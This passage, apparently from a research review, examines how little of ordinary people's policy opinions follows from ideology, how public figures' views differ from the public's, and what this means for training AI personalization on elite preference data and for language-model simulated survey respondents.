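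Randomness also limits how well any model can score. If 23% of people reverse their choice when asked again, the best possible accuracy is about 87% when everyone has an equally strong leaning, and 77% when some people have fixed preferences and the rest choose at random. Labels inferred from a celebrity's public record are less affected by this limit, because the labeler can apply one rule, such as "Halle Berry eats a ketogenic diet", every time. A method that scores 85% on celebrities and 75% on ordinary users may therefore capture both groups' preferences about equally well.

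The simplest way to find out whether a user has a preference is to let them say they don't. Zaller reports that when a survey about President Bush's 2002 tax cuts offered the option of not having thought about it, 53% of less informed people and 24% of well-informed people gave no opinion. A question about government services, asked in interviews in 1990 and 1992, also offered this option, and 21% of respondents gave an opinion in only one interview and 7% in neither. If preference data collection required all of these people to choose between two answers, their choices would be recorded as preferences.

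## How much of an ordinary person's opinion follows from ideology?

Even if an assistant knew exactly how liberal or conservative a user was, it would still predict the user's views on most issues poorly. Using data from 2014, Lauderdale and colleagues estimated that ideology accounted for only about a seventh of the variation in Americans' answers on prominent issues. About half of the rest came from stable opinions that ideology doesn't predict, and the other half from answers that changed between interviews. State legislators' answers followed ideology far more closely.

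Converse measured how tightly opinions were linked and how stable they were, but combined the two findings only in words. Lauderdale and colleagues think this helped turn the later debate into yes-or-no questions, such as whether voters have real opinions. They asked instead how much of the variation in opinions is real, and how much of the real part is ideological.

### Three parts of an answer

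A simple left-right model of opinion has one term for ideology and one for everything else. Lauderdale and colleagues split the second term in two:

$$y^{*}_{ijt} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \nu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $y^{*}_{ijt}$ is how conservative person $i$'s answer to question $j$ is in interview $t$, on a continuous scale that underlies the survey's answer options. The first term combines the person's left-right position, $\theta_i$, with the strength of the question's link to ideology, $\lambda_j$. The second term, $\nu_{ij}$, is how far the person's view on that question consistently differs from what their ideology predicts. The third term, $\varepsilon_{ijt}$, is whatever differs between interviews, such as a misread question, a guess or a passing thought.

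The model treats the three terms as unrelated, so their variances add up. If $\theta_i$ has a variance of 1, and $\omega_j^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the variances of the second and third terms, then

$$\text{ideology's share on question } j = \frac{\lambda_j^2}{\lambda_j^2 + \omega_j^2 + \sigma_j^2}$$

"Ideology" here means only the single dimension that best predicts people's answers across all the questions. People can have a position on it without calling themselves liberal or conservative.

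Researchers need to ask the same people twice to separate the last two terms, because a firm but unusual opinion looks the same as a random answer in a single survey. They can then work out the shares from two correlations. If each answer has a total variance of 1, answers to two different questions should have a correlation of $\lambda_j\lambda_k$, which reflects ideology alone. Answers to the same question in two interviews should have a correlation of $\lambda_j^2 + \omega_j^2$, which also includes the idiosyncratic part. The difference between this second correlation and 1 is the share due to instability.

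For *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) surveyed 1,137 Americans in early January 2014 on 13 issues, including taxes, Medicare, abortion and gun control, and surveyed 513 of them again in late February. Each question offered seven concrete policies. The middle one was usually the status quo, with the typical Democratic and Republican positions on either side of it, and two more extreme policies beyond each party's position.

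Broockman found an average correlation of 0.56 between answers to the same question and 0.13 between answers to different questions. A rough calculation from these two numbers gives 13% for ideology, 43% for idiosyncratic opinion (0.56 minus 0.13) and 44% for instability. The full model gave almost the same result:

| Part of the variation | Average share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 14% | 11–17% |
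| Idiosyncratic opinion | 42% | 38–45% |
| Instability | 45% | 41–48% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Ideology therefore explains about a quarter of the stable variation. Broockman points out that noisy questions can't fully explain this. If people's answers reflected only ideology and error, answers to the same question asked twice would be about as weakly correlated as answers to different questions.

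The share of opinion that followed from ideology varied by issue. Opinions on Medicare, taxes, Social Security and health care were the most ideological. Opinions on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, but people's other views hardly predicted them. Opinions on unions were the least stable and had little connection to ideology. An assistant could make a weak guess about a user's view of Medicare, but it would have to ask about immigration. If it asked about unions, the user might give a different answer the next time.

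### How firm is the 14%?

The estimate depends partly on how many ideological dimensions the analysis allows. When Lauderdale and colleagues allowed two instead of one, the share that ideology explained rose from 14% to 24%. Instability stayed the same, so the increase came entirely from the idiosyncratic part, which fell to about 31%. Some opinions that look idiosyncratic on a single left-right scale are therefore predictable with a second dimension.

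Merging the seven answer options into three (left of the status quo, the status quo and right of it) raised ideology's share to 20%. This time the increase came from a drop in instability, because people were more consistent about the direction in which they wanted policy to move than about how far. This suggests that a personalization system can more safely record that a user "wants stricter gun laws" than record the exact law the user chose.

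Other methods give higher figures. *Moderates* (Broockman and Lauderdale, 2025) reports that standard factor analysis attributes about 30% of the variation in expressed opinions to a single dimension, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Two features of the survey probably made opinion look more ideological than it is. The people who returned for the second interview knew slightly more about politics than those who didn't, and all the issues were prominent enough for the parties to have clear positions. Lauderdale and colleagues expect less ideology, less idiosyncratic opinion and more instability on obscure issues. But the data are from 2014, and Americans' opinions may have become more tightly linked since then.

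With only two interviews, the model also counts real changes of mind as instability. This is probably a small problem because the interviews were about six weeks apart, and Lauderdale and colleagues found very little sign that people's overall ideology had shifted in that time.

### The same questions for state legislators

In April 2013, Broockman had asked sitting state legislators the same questions. The legislators answered only once, so Lauderdale and colleagues compared them with citizens using a single interview per person and only the questions both groups had answered. Ideology explained 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens.

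The legislators were a convenience sample (those Broockman could reach), so the 55% could be off by a good deal. Still, citizens' careless answers probably don't explain the whole gap. Removing all the instability from citizens' answers would raise ideology's share to about 25%, which is less than half the legislators' figure, even with no such correction to the legislators' answers.

A single interview can't show what makes up the other 45% of the variation among legislators. If their answers were as unstable as citizens', instability would account for all of it, and legislators would have no stable opinions that their ideology doesn't predict. Since other research suggests that elites answer more consistently, they probably have some. A personalization method tested on senators would still need to learn some exceptions, but fewer than it would for most users.

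Knowing more about politics brings citizens only part of the way toward legislators. Lauderdale and colleagues split the public at the median score on eight factual questions and fitted a separate ideological dimension for each half:

| Part of the variation | Less knowledgeable half | More knowledgeable half |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 12% | 23% |
| Instability | 51% | 38% |
| Remainder (idiosyncratic opinion) | 37% | 39% |

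The better-informed half gave more ideological and more stable answers, but idiosyncratic opinions were about as common in both halves, so people do not simply grow out of them as they learn about politics. A well-informed user may have firmer opinions than other users but just as many that an assistant could not infer.

Views on guns and unions were the best predictors of views on other issues in the less knowledgeable half, but among the worst in the more knowledgeable half. A model trained on well-informed users could therefore give too little weight to the answers that best predict the views of less knowledgeable users.

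### How well could a model predict one answer?

The shares put a ceiling on prediction. If a model knows one part of the variation perfectly and nothing else, its predictions can have a correlation with a person's answer of at most

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\text{share of the variation that the model knows}}$$

This is $\sqrt{0.14}$, or about 0.37, for a citizen's ideology, and about $\sqrt{0.55}$, or 0.74, for all of a citizen's stable views, ideological and idiosyncratic. The remaining gap to 1 is instability, which no information about the person's lasting opinions can remove.

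Correlations are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into guesses. Suppose a model only has to say whether a person's answer falls in the more liberal or the more conservative half of their group. If the underlying scores follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, the chance of a correct guess is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

The table applies this to several kinds of information. The first row assumes that all issues are equally tied to ideology and that the model uses the other answers only to estimate the person's ideology.

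| What the model knows | Correlation with one answer | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen's answers on 12 other issues | 0.30 | 60% |
| A citizen's exact ideology | 0.37 | 62% |
| A citizen's earlier answer to the same question | 0.56 | 69% |
| All of a citizen's stable views | 0.74 | 77% |
| A legislator's exact ideology | 0.74 | 77% |

By this estimate, asking a citizen about an issue once is more useful for predicting their opinion on it than knowing their ideology perfectly, and much more useful than asking about a dozen other issues. Ideology alone predicts a legislator's answer about as well as complete knowledge of a citizen's stable views predicts the citizen's answer. A method that learned only where each person stands from left to right could therefore score well in a test on legislators, but it would be right about 62% of the time for citizens, compared with 50% for a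 coin toss.

These ceilings hold only if the model of Lauderdale and colleagues is right. They also use shares averaged across issues, so the ceiling for Medicare would be higher than the one for immigration. Survey respondents choose from seven options instead of a continuous scale, which would lower the ceilings slightly. A second ideological dimension would raise the ceiling for ideology from 0.37 to about 0.49.

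Unlike a pollster, an assistant should also serve the opinion that the user really holds, without trying to reproduce the noise in a particular answer. Ideology predicts this stable opinion somewhat better than it predicts a particular answer. It explains a quarter of the stable variation, so its correlation with the stable opinion is about 0.5, and a guess based on it would be right two times in three. That may be good enough for choosing an example in a reply about tax policy, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which side of the immigration debate the user wants to hear.

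### Mixed opinions that average out to the middle

Most people with many idiosyncratic opinions end up near the center of an ideological scale. Someone might want to tax the rich far more and deport all undocumented immigrants. Averaging the two positions makes this person look moderate, although a moderate proposal on either issue would disappoint them. Broockman calls such people "ideologically mixed".

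On the typical issue in Broockman's survey, 18% of citizens chose the moderate policy, and about 45% chose a policy beyond the parties' positions. But when Broockman averaged each person's answers across all the issues, most people landed close to the middle. People with middling ideology scores were no more likely than consistent liberals or conservatives to support moderate policies.

Legislators also chose the moderate policy 18% of the time, and they chose the most extreme policies slightly less often than citizens did. But a legislator who was to the left of the Democratic Party on one issue was usually to its left on most others. A legislator's average position across issues therefore described their opinions well, but the same average hid what many citizens wanted.

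As a small example in *The Delegate Paradox*, Ahler and Broockman took the five survey respondents closest to the ideological middle of a California congressional district in 2009 and compared their answers on five bills with the votes of their representative, Adam Schiff. Three of the respondents each supported four of the five bills, so they had identical ideology scores. But one opposed the clean energy bill, another the economic stimulus and the third a law on pay discrimination. An assistant could have inferred from their scores that each opposed one bill, but not which one.

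Schiff voted for all five bills, which matched 18 of the respondents' 25 answers. No other set of votes would have matched more, because most of the five respondents supported each bill. A model that copied Schiff's positions would have looked fairly accurate on average. But it would have made at least one error for every respondent, seven in total, and personalization should have helped in exactly those cases.

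People also seem to care about these exceptions. Ahler and Broockman ran experiments in which people chose between a politician who matched their overall ideology and one who matched their views on particular issues. Only about 30% preferred the ideological match, according to Broockman and Lauderdale's summary. Users might similarly prefer an assistant that remembers their view on gun control to one that gets their general leaning right, although choosing a politician is a different task from choosing an answer.

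### Are people in the middle really moderate?

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), however, argue in *Moderates* that many people who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers are moderate on the issues themselves. Someone might oppose abolishing the minimum wage, a liberal answer, and also oppose raising it to $15 an hour, a conservative one. Both answers fit a single centrist position, and a model that knew the person's ideology could have predicted them.

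To find such people, Fowler and colleagues analyzed the answers of more than 280,000 respondents to US surveys from 2012 to 2018, along with a smaller 2010 survey that had 133 policy questions. Their method estimates how likely each respondent is to belong to each of three types:

- ideological respondents, whose answers follow from a position on a left-right scale
- idiosyncratic respondents, who have real opinions that don't fit the scale
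- inattentive respondents, who are equally likely to give either answer to any question

The method classed 73% of respondents as ideological. Fowler and colleagues put about one in five Americans in the idiosyncratic group, in a passage quoted in Exploring the Problem Space's *why moderates rule*. Chris Tausanovitch, a co-author, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Political moderates are having their moment* (2022) that there is a gap between left and right among elected officials, but that among the public "the most common place to be is in the middle."

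Fowler and colleagues checked the classification in three ways. In the 2010 survey, ideological respondents near the center were much more likely than others to oppose both changes to the minimum wage. In 2014, on questions the method had not used, they were also much less likely than liberals or conservatives to take extreme positions, defined as answers fewer than 35% of people gave. Inattentive respondents gave extreme answers most often. Fowler and colleagues suggest that Broockman may have found so many extreme positions in the middle of the scale because he did not separate inattentive people from real moderates. In the third check, ideological respondents near the center fell between the liberals and the conservatives on all 14 policy questions from 2016 to 2018, while idiosyncratic respondents followed no consistent pattern, giving conservative answers on abortion and liberal ones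 on the minimum wage. This check is weaker than the others because the average for a group of people with mixed opinions could also fall between liberals and conservatives.

Broockman and Lauderdale replied that the method exaggerates how many people are ideological. It allows ideological respondents to hold any position from left to right, but it gives all idiosyncratic respondents the same set of probabilities. If those probabilities fit a person who is liberal on economics and conservative on social issues, they won't fit someone with the reverse combination. The method will usually class that second person as an ideological moderate, because their liberal and conservative opinions cancel out.

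Broockman and Lauderdale tested the method on simulated people whose views on 15 subjects were unrelated. It classed 75% of them as ideological and 44% as ideological moderates, but it did recognize 94% of simulated people whose views came entirely from ideology. They also created artificial versions of the real surveys that kept the correlations between questions but had no separate types of people. The method found about as many ideological respondents in these as in the originals, so the 73% figure is not good evidence that most real people belong to that type.

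This objection only partly undermines the two checks, since they were based on specific positions. But a yes-or-no question cannot show directly that someone wants a moderate policy, and an unpopular answer is not necessarily extreme. Broockman's seven-option questions are better for distinguishing moderate views from extreme ones, although they may exaggerate extremity. Someone choosing at random would pick one of the four options beyond the parties' positions 57% of the time. Since many answers changed between interviews, some of the 45% who chose such policies probably didn't hold extreme views.

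It is therefore still uncertain how many Americans are moderate on individual issues, but the two sides are closer on how well ideology predicts a person's particular opinions, which matters most for personalization. Fowler and colleagues accept that a person's past answer to a question predicts their next answer to it better than their average ideology does. Their method identifies which of three simple descriptions fits a person best, and ideology can fit best without being accurate enough to predict a particular opinion. They also found that fewer people fell in the idiosyncratic group when the model had two ideological dimensions, much as a second dimension reduced the idiosyncratic share for Lauderdale and colleagues.

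A user with a middling ideology score may be moderate on every issue or hold a mix of left-wing and right-wing opinions. A balanced answer will suit a moderate user, but it may suit a user with mixed opinions on hardly any issue. To tell which kind of user it has, an assistant has to ask about a few issues separately and include a middle position among the options.

### Ideological, innocent and idiosyncratic voters

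Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan applied the argument to Britain in their 2026 book, *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*. They describe two common views of voters and add a third. The "ideological voter" has opinions that follow from a position on one or a few dimensions. The "innocent voter" has no meaningful opinion on most issues and gives unstable answers except when repeating a party's position. The "idiosyncratic voter" has meaningful opinions on some issues, but the issues and the combination of opinions vary from person to person.

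British panel data support all three accounts. The ideological and innocent accounts each explained important parts of public opinion, but idiosyncratic opinions were also widespread and significantly affected people's political choices. The American results are therefore less likely to come only from having two large parties that each combine many unrelated positions. The British findings also fit Ahler and Broockman's experiments, since voters in both countries seem to act on opinions that their ideology doesn't predict.

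Each account calls for a different kind of assistant. An assistant could infer most of an ideological voter's opinions from the answers to a few well-chosen questions. For an innocent voter, the person's party may be the most useful thing to learn. An idiosyncratic voter would have to state each opinion separately. The same person may need all three approaches, for example if they have ideological views on taxes, an unusual but firm view on immigration and no real opinion about unions.

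## Do public figures want different things from the public?

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports that 93% of the US technology entrepreneurs surveyed thought it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand is high, compared with 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans among the general public. A model that learned about fair prices from these entrepreneurs would start with a view that about half its users don't share. But the size and even the direction of such gaps depend on the issue and on which public figures researchers ask. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argues that his colleagues often overstate the gap between elites and the public.

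### Positions and links

A gap in average positions is a different problem from a difference in how opinions are linked. Suppose researchers ask 100 senators, 100 actors and 100 ordinary users whether they want higher taxes and whether they want more money for childcare. The numbers here are invented:

| Group | Want both | Only higher taxes | Only childcare money | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
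| Senators | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Actors | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Ordinary users | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Half the senators and half the users support each policy. But 80% of the senators who want higher taxes also want the childcare money, compared with 50% of the users who want higher taxes. You can't predict an actor's view on childcare from their view on taxes, and the same is true of users, but 80% of the actors support each policy, 30 points more than the users.

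For a user who opposes higher taxes, a model trained on the senators predicts a 20% chance of wanting more childcare money, and one trained on the actors predicts 80%. The right figure is 50%. The actors' model is too high for everyone, so a developer could find the error by comparing its average prediction with a poll of users, and then subtract 30 points. The senators' model would pass that check because it is too low for opponents of higher taxes and too high for supporters, and these errors cancel out in the average.

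### Liberal on taxes, conservative on regulation

Broockman and colleagues drew their entrepreneurs from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They approached 4,245 founders and chief executives and got 691 responses. They dropped 88 of these because the respondents were neither US citizens nor residents. They put the same questions to 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public, nearly all in the same week of February 2017.

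One question asked people to choose among four combinations of views. The government should or should not regulate business tightly, and it should or should not tax the wealthy to fund social programs. Adding up the answers gives the share of each group that supports each policy:

| Group | Tax the wealthy | Regulate tightly | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology entrepreneurs | 78% | 21% | 49% |
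| Democrats in the public | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Republicans in the public | 63% | 38% | 51% |
| Millionaires in the public | 62% | 41% | 52% |
| Democratic donors | 97% | 64% | 81% |
| Republican donors | 24% | 4% | 14% |

The entrepreneurs are 15 points more favorable to taxing the wealthy than ordinary Republicans are, and 17 points less favorable to regulation. These gaps nearly cancel out in the average, so using it as an ideology score would make the entrepreneurs look almost identical to ordinary Republicans, although 61% of the entrepreneurs identify as Democrats. A model that used the score would underestimate the entrepreneurs' support for taxing the wealthy and overestimate their support for regulation.

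The two opinions are about equally linked in these two groups. Gamma, the measure Converse used, is 0.34 for the entrepreneurs and 0.42 for the Republicans, though both figures are rough because fewer than 20 entrepreneurs wanted regulation without the taxes. So the difference between the groups is almost purely one of positions, like the difference between the actors and the users.

Gaps on individual questions can be very large. Among the entrepreneurs, 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, while most ordinary Democrats wanted firing to be harder. About 74% of the entrepreneurs wanted labor unions to lose influence, compared with 33% of ordinary Democrats. On social issues, the entrepreneurs were 0.19 more liberal than ordinary Democrats on a scale from 0 to 1.

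To test whether self-interest explained the answers about Uber, Broockman and colleagues instead asked a random half of each sample about florists who raise their prices on holidays. The entrepreneurs had nothing to gain, but 96% called the practice fair. Majorities of both Democrats (61%) and Republicans (58%) in the public called it unfair. The entrepreneurs seem to have a general view of markets that most people don't share, and this difference could matter when a user asks an assistant whether a hotel or a plumber has overcharged them.

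Being rich doesn't explain it either. The millionaires in the public were more favorable to regulation than the entrepreneurs and less liberal on redistribution, globalization and social issues. There were only about 70 of these millionaires, so their percentages are imprecise, but the donor results support the same conclusion. Many donors are millionaires too, yet the two parties' donors are further apart than any other groups in the table, so knowing only that someone is rich isn't useful for predicting their opinions.

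### Gaps that come from careless answers

Some of what looks like disagreement may be noise in the public's answers. Broockman and colleagues asked whether people would like to live in a society where the government provides only defense and police, a question taken from Page, Bartels and Seawright's 2013 research on wealthy Americans. Among the entrepreneurs, 24% agreed, compared with 44% of Democrats in the public. Yet 90% of all Democrats in the public had chosen an option that included taxing the wealthy for social programs. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of these Democrats gave both answers.

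Answers like these pull a group's average toward the middle. If a share $n$ of a group answers a yes-or-no question at random, and a share $p$ of everyone else says yes, then

$$\text{observed share} = (1-n)\,p + \frac{n}{2}$$

Suppose that among both politicians and the public, 90% of people with an opinion support a policy. Suppose also that 40% of the public, but no politicians, choose "support" or "oppose" at random. The survey will show 90% support among politicians and 74% among the public, a 16-point gap even though the groups' real opinions don't differ. Correcting a model's initial estimate of public support to 74% would improve its predictions of survey answers, but it would not help the assistant give anyone what they want.

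### Foreign policy leaders and their picture of the public

Researchers have most regularly put the same questions to elites and the public about foreign policy. The *2024 Opinion Leaders Survey* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, 2024) covered 471 foreign policy leaders, including some from labor unions and religious institutions. *US Opinion Leaders Deeply Divided on Israel-Gaza War* (El Baz, Kafura and colleagues) reports that these leaders were more divided by party over the Middle East than the public was. Leaders can be more divided than the public even if the two groups have the same average position, as with the senators in the invented example.

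An average for "leaders" also depends on who the researchers invite. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs warns in its *2016 opinion leader survey* that its sample of more than 400 professionals cannot be compared with a scientific sample of the public in terms of margins of error. Inviting more think tank staff and fewer union officials could change the average even if nobody changed their mind. The same is true of any set of celebrities. The average position on taxes among the fifty people in WikiPersona depends on which names GPT-4 chose.

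Elites have a poor idea of how far they differ from the public. In the surveys by Kertzer and colleagues, leaders estimated what share of Americans held each of 24 views on foreign policy, and their average estimate was close to the truth for only one. In 2020, for example, 91% of leaders overestimated how many Americans wanted to reduce the US commitment to NATO. Across the questions, the estimates correlated at just 0.06 with actual public support, compared with 0.58 to 0.82 in studies of domestic policy.

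Nearly all these errors made the public look more isolationist than it is. Kertzer and colleagues explain them with a simple model of how people guess others' views:

$$\text{guess} = D \times \text{own view} + (1-D)\times \text{stereotype}$$

Here $D$ is how similar the other group seems, from 0 to 1. Suppose an official favors free trade (100 on a scale of support) and has a stereotype that only 40% of the public does. If the public seems quite different from the official ($D$ = 0.2), the official guesses that 52% favor it. If the public seems similar ($D$ = 0.8), the guess is 88%. If the true figure is 75%, the first guess overstates the disagreement between the official and the public, and the second understates it. American politicians tend to understate disagreement on domestic issues, while foreign policy leaders mostly overstate it.

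A developer who suspects that a model trained on public figures' preferences doesn't reflect what ordinary users want could make either mistake when correcting it by intuition. Asking a sample of users would be safer. Ordinary people may also guess public opinion better than experts do, since in a 2018 survey by Kertzer and colleagues the public misjudged it less than elites did.

### Do elites react differently?

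Public figures can differ from the public in how they make choices, as well as in the views they report in surveys. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors of judgment as other people. They were more inclined to keep investing in a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and to stick with a policy when the question presented it as the status quo. Their willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether a question described the outcomes as gains or losses. They also weighed the future against the present differently from other people.

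Each preference label records a choice, so status quo bias can affect it. If a senator picks the answer that recommends keeping a current pension plan, the choice may partly reflect that bias, but a model trained on the label could learn it as a view about pensions. According to Sheffer and colleagues, ordinary users have a weaker form of the same bias.

Kertzer reached a more reassuring conclusion from a larger body of evidence. His *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) is a meta-analysis of experiments that researchers ran in parallel on political elites and ordinary citizens. For each experimental treatment, it compares the effect on the two groups:

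$$\text{difference} = (\bar{y}^{\,E}_{1} - \bar{y}^{\,E}_{0}) - (\bar{y}^{\,P}_{1} - \bar{y}^{\,P}_{0})$$

$E$ and $P$ are the average answers of elites and the public, with the treatment (subscript 1) and without it (subscript 0). Only 19 of 162 such differences (11.7%) were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found that this result held in many robustness tests.

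In 2018, Kertzer and colleagues asked 588 foreign policy leaders and 1,000 members of the public whether the US should send its military to push out an invading army. They told half of each group that NATO supported the mission and the other half that NATO opposed it. NATO's support made both groups more willing to intervene, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. Elites were less supportive than the public when NATO opposed the mission, but the two groups were about equally supportive when NATO approved.

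Five experiments by Curtis Bram, of the University of Texas at Dallas, support the same conclusion. Local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance. The most willing were committed ideologues, politicians in closely fought districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. A person's situation and convictions seem to have mattered more than whether they held office.

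The 162 comparisons are limited evidence because most elite samples are small, and a difference that isn't significant may still be real. With samples the size of those in the NATO experiment, a treatment that moved the public by 0.4 standard deviations and elites by 0.2 would produce a significant difference only about half the time, even before correcting for multiple tests.

The other reason is that the formula subtracts any constant gap between the two groups' positions. If elites are 20 points more supportive of free trade both with and without the treatment, the formula gives zero. Elites and the public could therefore respond to every new argument in the same way and still want different things. Knowing that they react similarly is useful to an assistant mainly when a user asks to hear the case for something, and doesn't help it work out what the user already thinks.

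Kertzer also found that elites and the public hold similar foreign policy attitudes once the analysis controls for their demographic characteristics. For example, if diplomats favor trade more than the average voter does, that may be mostly because diplomats tend to have degrees, and voters with degrees also favor trade. This is the strongest reason to think that researchers could correct data from public figures by adjusting for education, age and income.

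### What reweighting can repair

The usual adjustment is to reweight the sample. Researchers divide people into groups, such as those with and without a university degree, and count each group in proportion to its size in the public:

$$\text{reweighted average} = \sum_{g} s_g\, \bar{y}_g$$

Here $s_g$ is the share of the public in group $g$, and $\bar{y}_g$ is the average opinion of the public figures in that group. Suppose 45 of 50 public figures (90%) have a degree, compared with 35% of the public, and that 80% of people with degrees and 60% of people without support free trade, famous or not. Then 78% of the public figures and 67% of the public support it. Reweighting the public figures gives 0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 60% = 67%, which removes the whole gap.

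It does so at a cost in precision. Each of the five public figures without a degree now counts for 13% of the result, and each of the others for less than 1%. A standard formula for the effective sample size, with $w_i$ as the weight of person $i$, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In this example, the fifty public figures provide about as much information about the public's average as eleven randomly chosen people would.

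Reweighting cannot remove an effect of fame or office itself. If being famous raises support for free trade by 10 points among people with and without degrees alike, the reweighted average will be 77%, still 10 points too high. Researchers could estimate that effect by surveying ordinary people, but then they would no longer need data from public figures to find the public's average.

Public figures also differ from the public in ways that led them into their careers. Broockman and colleagues found the same differences between entrepreneurs and the other groups even after controlling for education, gender, age and income. They then surveyed Stanford undergraduates, who had not yet made any money in technology. Computer science majors were less favorable to regulation than college-educated Democrats in the public, and biology majors showed this pattern less strongly. Students in the two majors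 are about the same age and attend the same university, so weighting by age and education could not have corrected for the difference. Weighting by attitudes toward markets might, but researchers would first have to measure those attitudes in the public.

Kertzer's findings and the entrepreneur survey are compatible. Demographics seem to account for much of the gap between foreign policy elites and the public, but for little of the gap on regulation between technology entrepreneurs and everyone else. Developers would have to check each kind of public figure and each subject separately.

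Some groups are missing from the data. WikiPersona, for example, includes no poor people, so the formula has no $\bar{y}_g$ to multiply by their share of the public. Researchers would have to assume that poor people want the same things as the least wealthy people in the data. Reweighting also doesn't remove correlations between opinions. If senators' views on taxes are correlated with their views on childcare at every age and education level, those views will still be correlated after reweighting.

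### Food, clothes and films

All these comparisons concern policy or political decisions. Broockman and colleagues came closest to everyday life with a scale of cosmopolitanism, on which the entrepreneurs scored very high. Two of its seven items asked whether people had ever eaten sushi or gone to an Indian restaurant, and the others covered travel, holding a passport and seeing oneself as a citizen of the world. Having eaten sushi doesn't show that someone prefers it, and a high score could come mostly from foreign trips.

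The claim that public figures also differ from the public in diet, style or entertainment is therefore an inference. It's plausible for diet, because an actress who is paid partly for how she looks has reasons that most people lack for following a strict diet, and she can afford the ingredients. There is less reason to expect a gap in films or music, since a tennis champion may well enjoy the same comedies as her fans.

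## Do language models make simulated citizens too consistent?

A language model prompted to answer as an ordinary American gives more consistent answers than real Americans do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. These models had no special training on senators or celebrities. So a developer who uses no preference data from public figures could still end up with a model that predicts that a user who dislikes taxes will also dislike childcare spending.

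### Building a simulated respondent

A simulated respondent is a language model that is given a description of a person and told to answer a survey as that person would. The description often comes from a real respondent's record. In the basic version that Bang and colleagues tested, the prompt contains the person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, followed by a survey question with numbered options and an instruction to answer with a single number. Most researchers use descriptions with about this little detail. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026) lists the usual kinds as short free-text sketches, a few demographic facts and summaries written by a model.

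With an open model, researchers can read the probability of each option and draw an answer at random according to those probabilities. If a persona has 60% on "support" and 40% on "oppose", about six draws in ten will support the policy. With a closed model, researchers usually see only the chosen answer. Repeating the question for hundreds or thousands of persona descriptions produces a simulated public, which costs far less than a survey.

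Language models can closely match the real public's average answers, which is the obvious test of a simulated public. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) asked four models ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. It scored the difference between the simulated and real distributions of answers from 0 (identical) to 1. When the models stated a probability for each option, three scored below 0.02 and the fourth scored 0.023.

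The same models got the structure of opinion wrong. In an extreme case, political views explained about 67% of the variation in confidence in banks in one simulated public, compared with about 1.5% among real Americans. For the typical combination of question and demographic group, the models overstated the explained share by 3 to 10 percentage points. Making liberals too liberal and conservatives too conservative can leave the overall average unchanged, as with the senators in the invented example about taxes and childcare.

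### Three models and three surveys

Bang and colleagues measured the links between answers directly. They used three US surveys:

- 622 people recruited online for an experiment on newspaper opinion pieces, who answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes
- 856 respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, who answered 12 questions on subjects such as redistribution, guns, abortion and free speech
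- 1,284 people from an experiment on news stories, who rated federal spending in five areas

Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, simulated respondents from all three surveys. GPT-6.1-Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, simulated only those from the first. The table compares each model's simulated respondents with the real respondents to that first survey. A value of 1 would be a perfect match.

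| Compared with real respondents | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on different subjects | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

For every model and every survey, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation among simulated citizens as among real people. Sampling error can't account for a gap this large, because two separate samples of real people differed by no more than about 20% on any of these measures.

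Bang and colleagues say that the simulated public answers like a population of ideologues, and a rough comparison with real politicians supports this. Lauderdale and colleagues' estimates imply that state legislators' answers were three to four times as correlated as citizens'. Qwen's simulated citizens seem to be more consistent than real citizens but less consistent than legislators, and GPT-6.1-Sol's may be more consistent than legislators, though the questions and measures differ.

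GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one call, so its early answers could influence its later ones, while the open models answered each question separately. This may have inflated GPT-6.1-Sol's correlations. A result from one frontier model tested in a different way is weak evidence that bigger models do worse, but there is no sign that they do better. Chen and colleagues gave every model one question at a time and found that the larger models overstated the importance of demographics at least as much as the smallest one, which had eight billion parameters.

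Reminding the model that real people often hold mixed views that don't follow a party line doesn't solve the problem either. When Bang and colleagues added this reminder, correlations between subjects fell by at most about 15%, and the answers within each party became even more alike. With the reminder, all of Gemma's personas gave the same answer about whether an atheist should be allowed to teach.

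### Why adding randomness is a poor remedy

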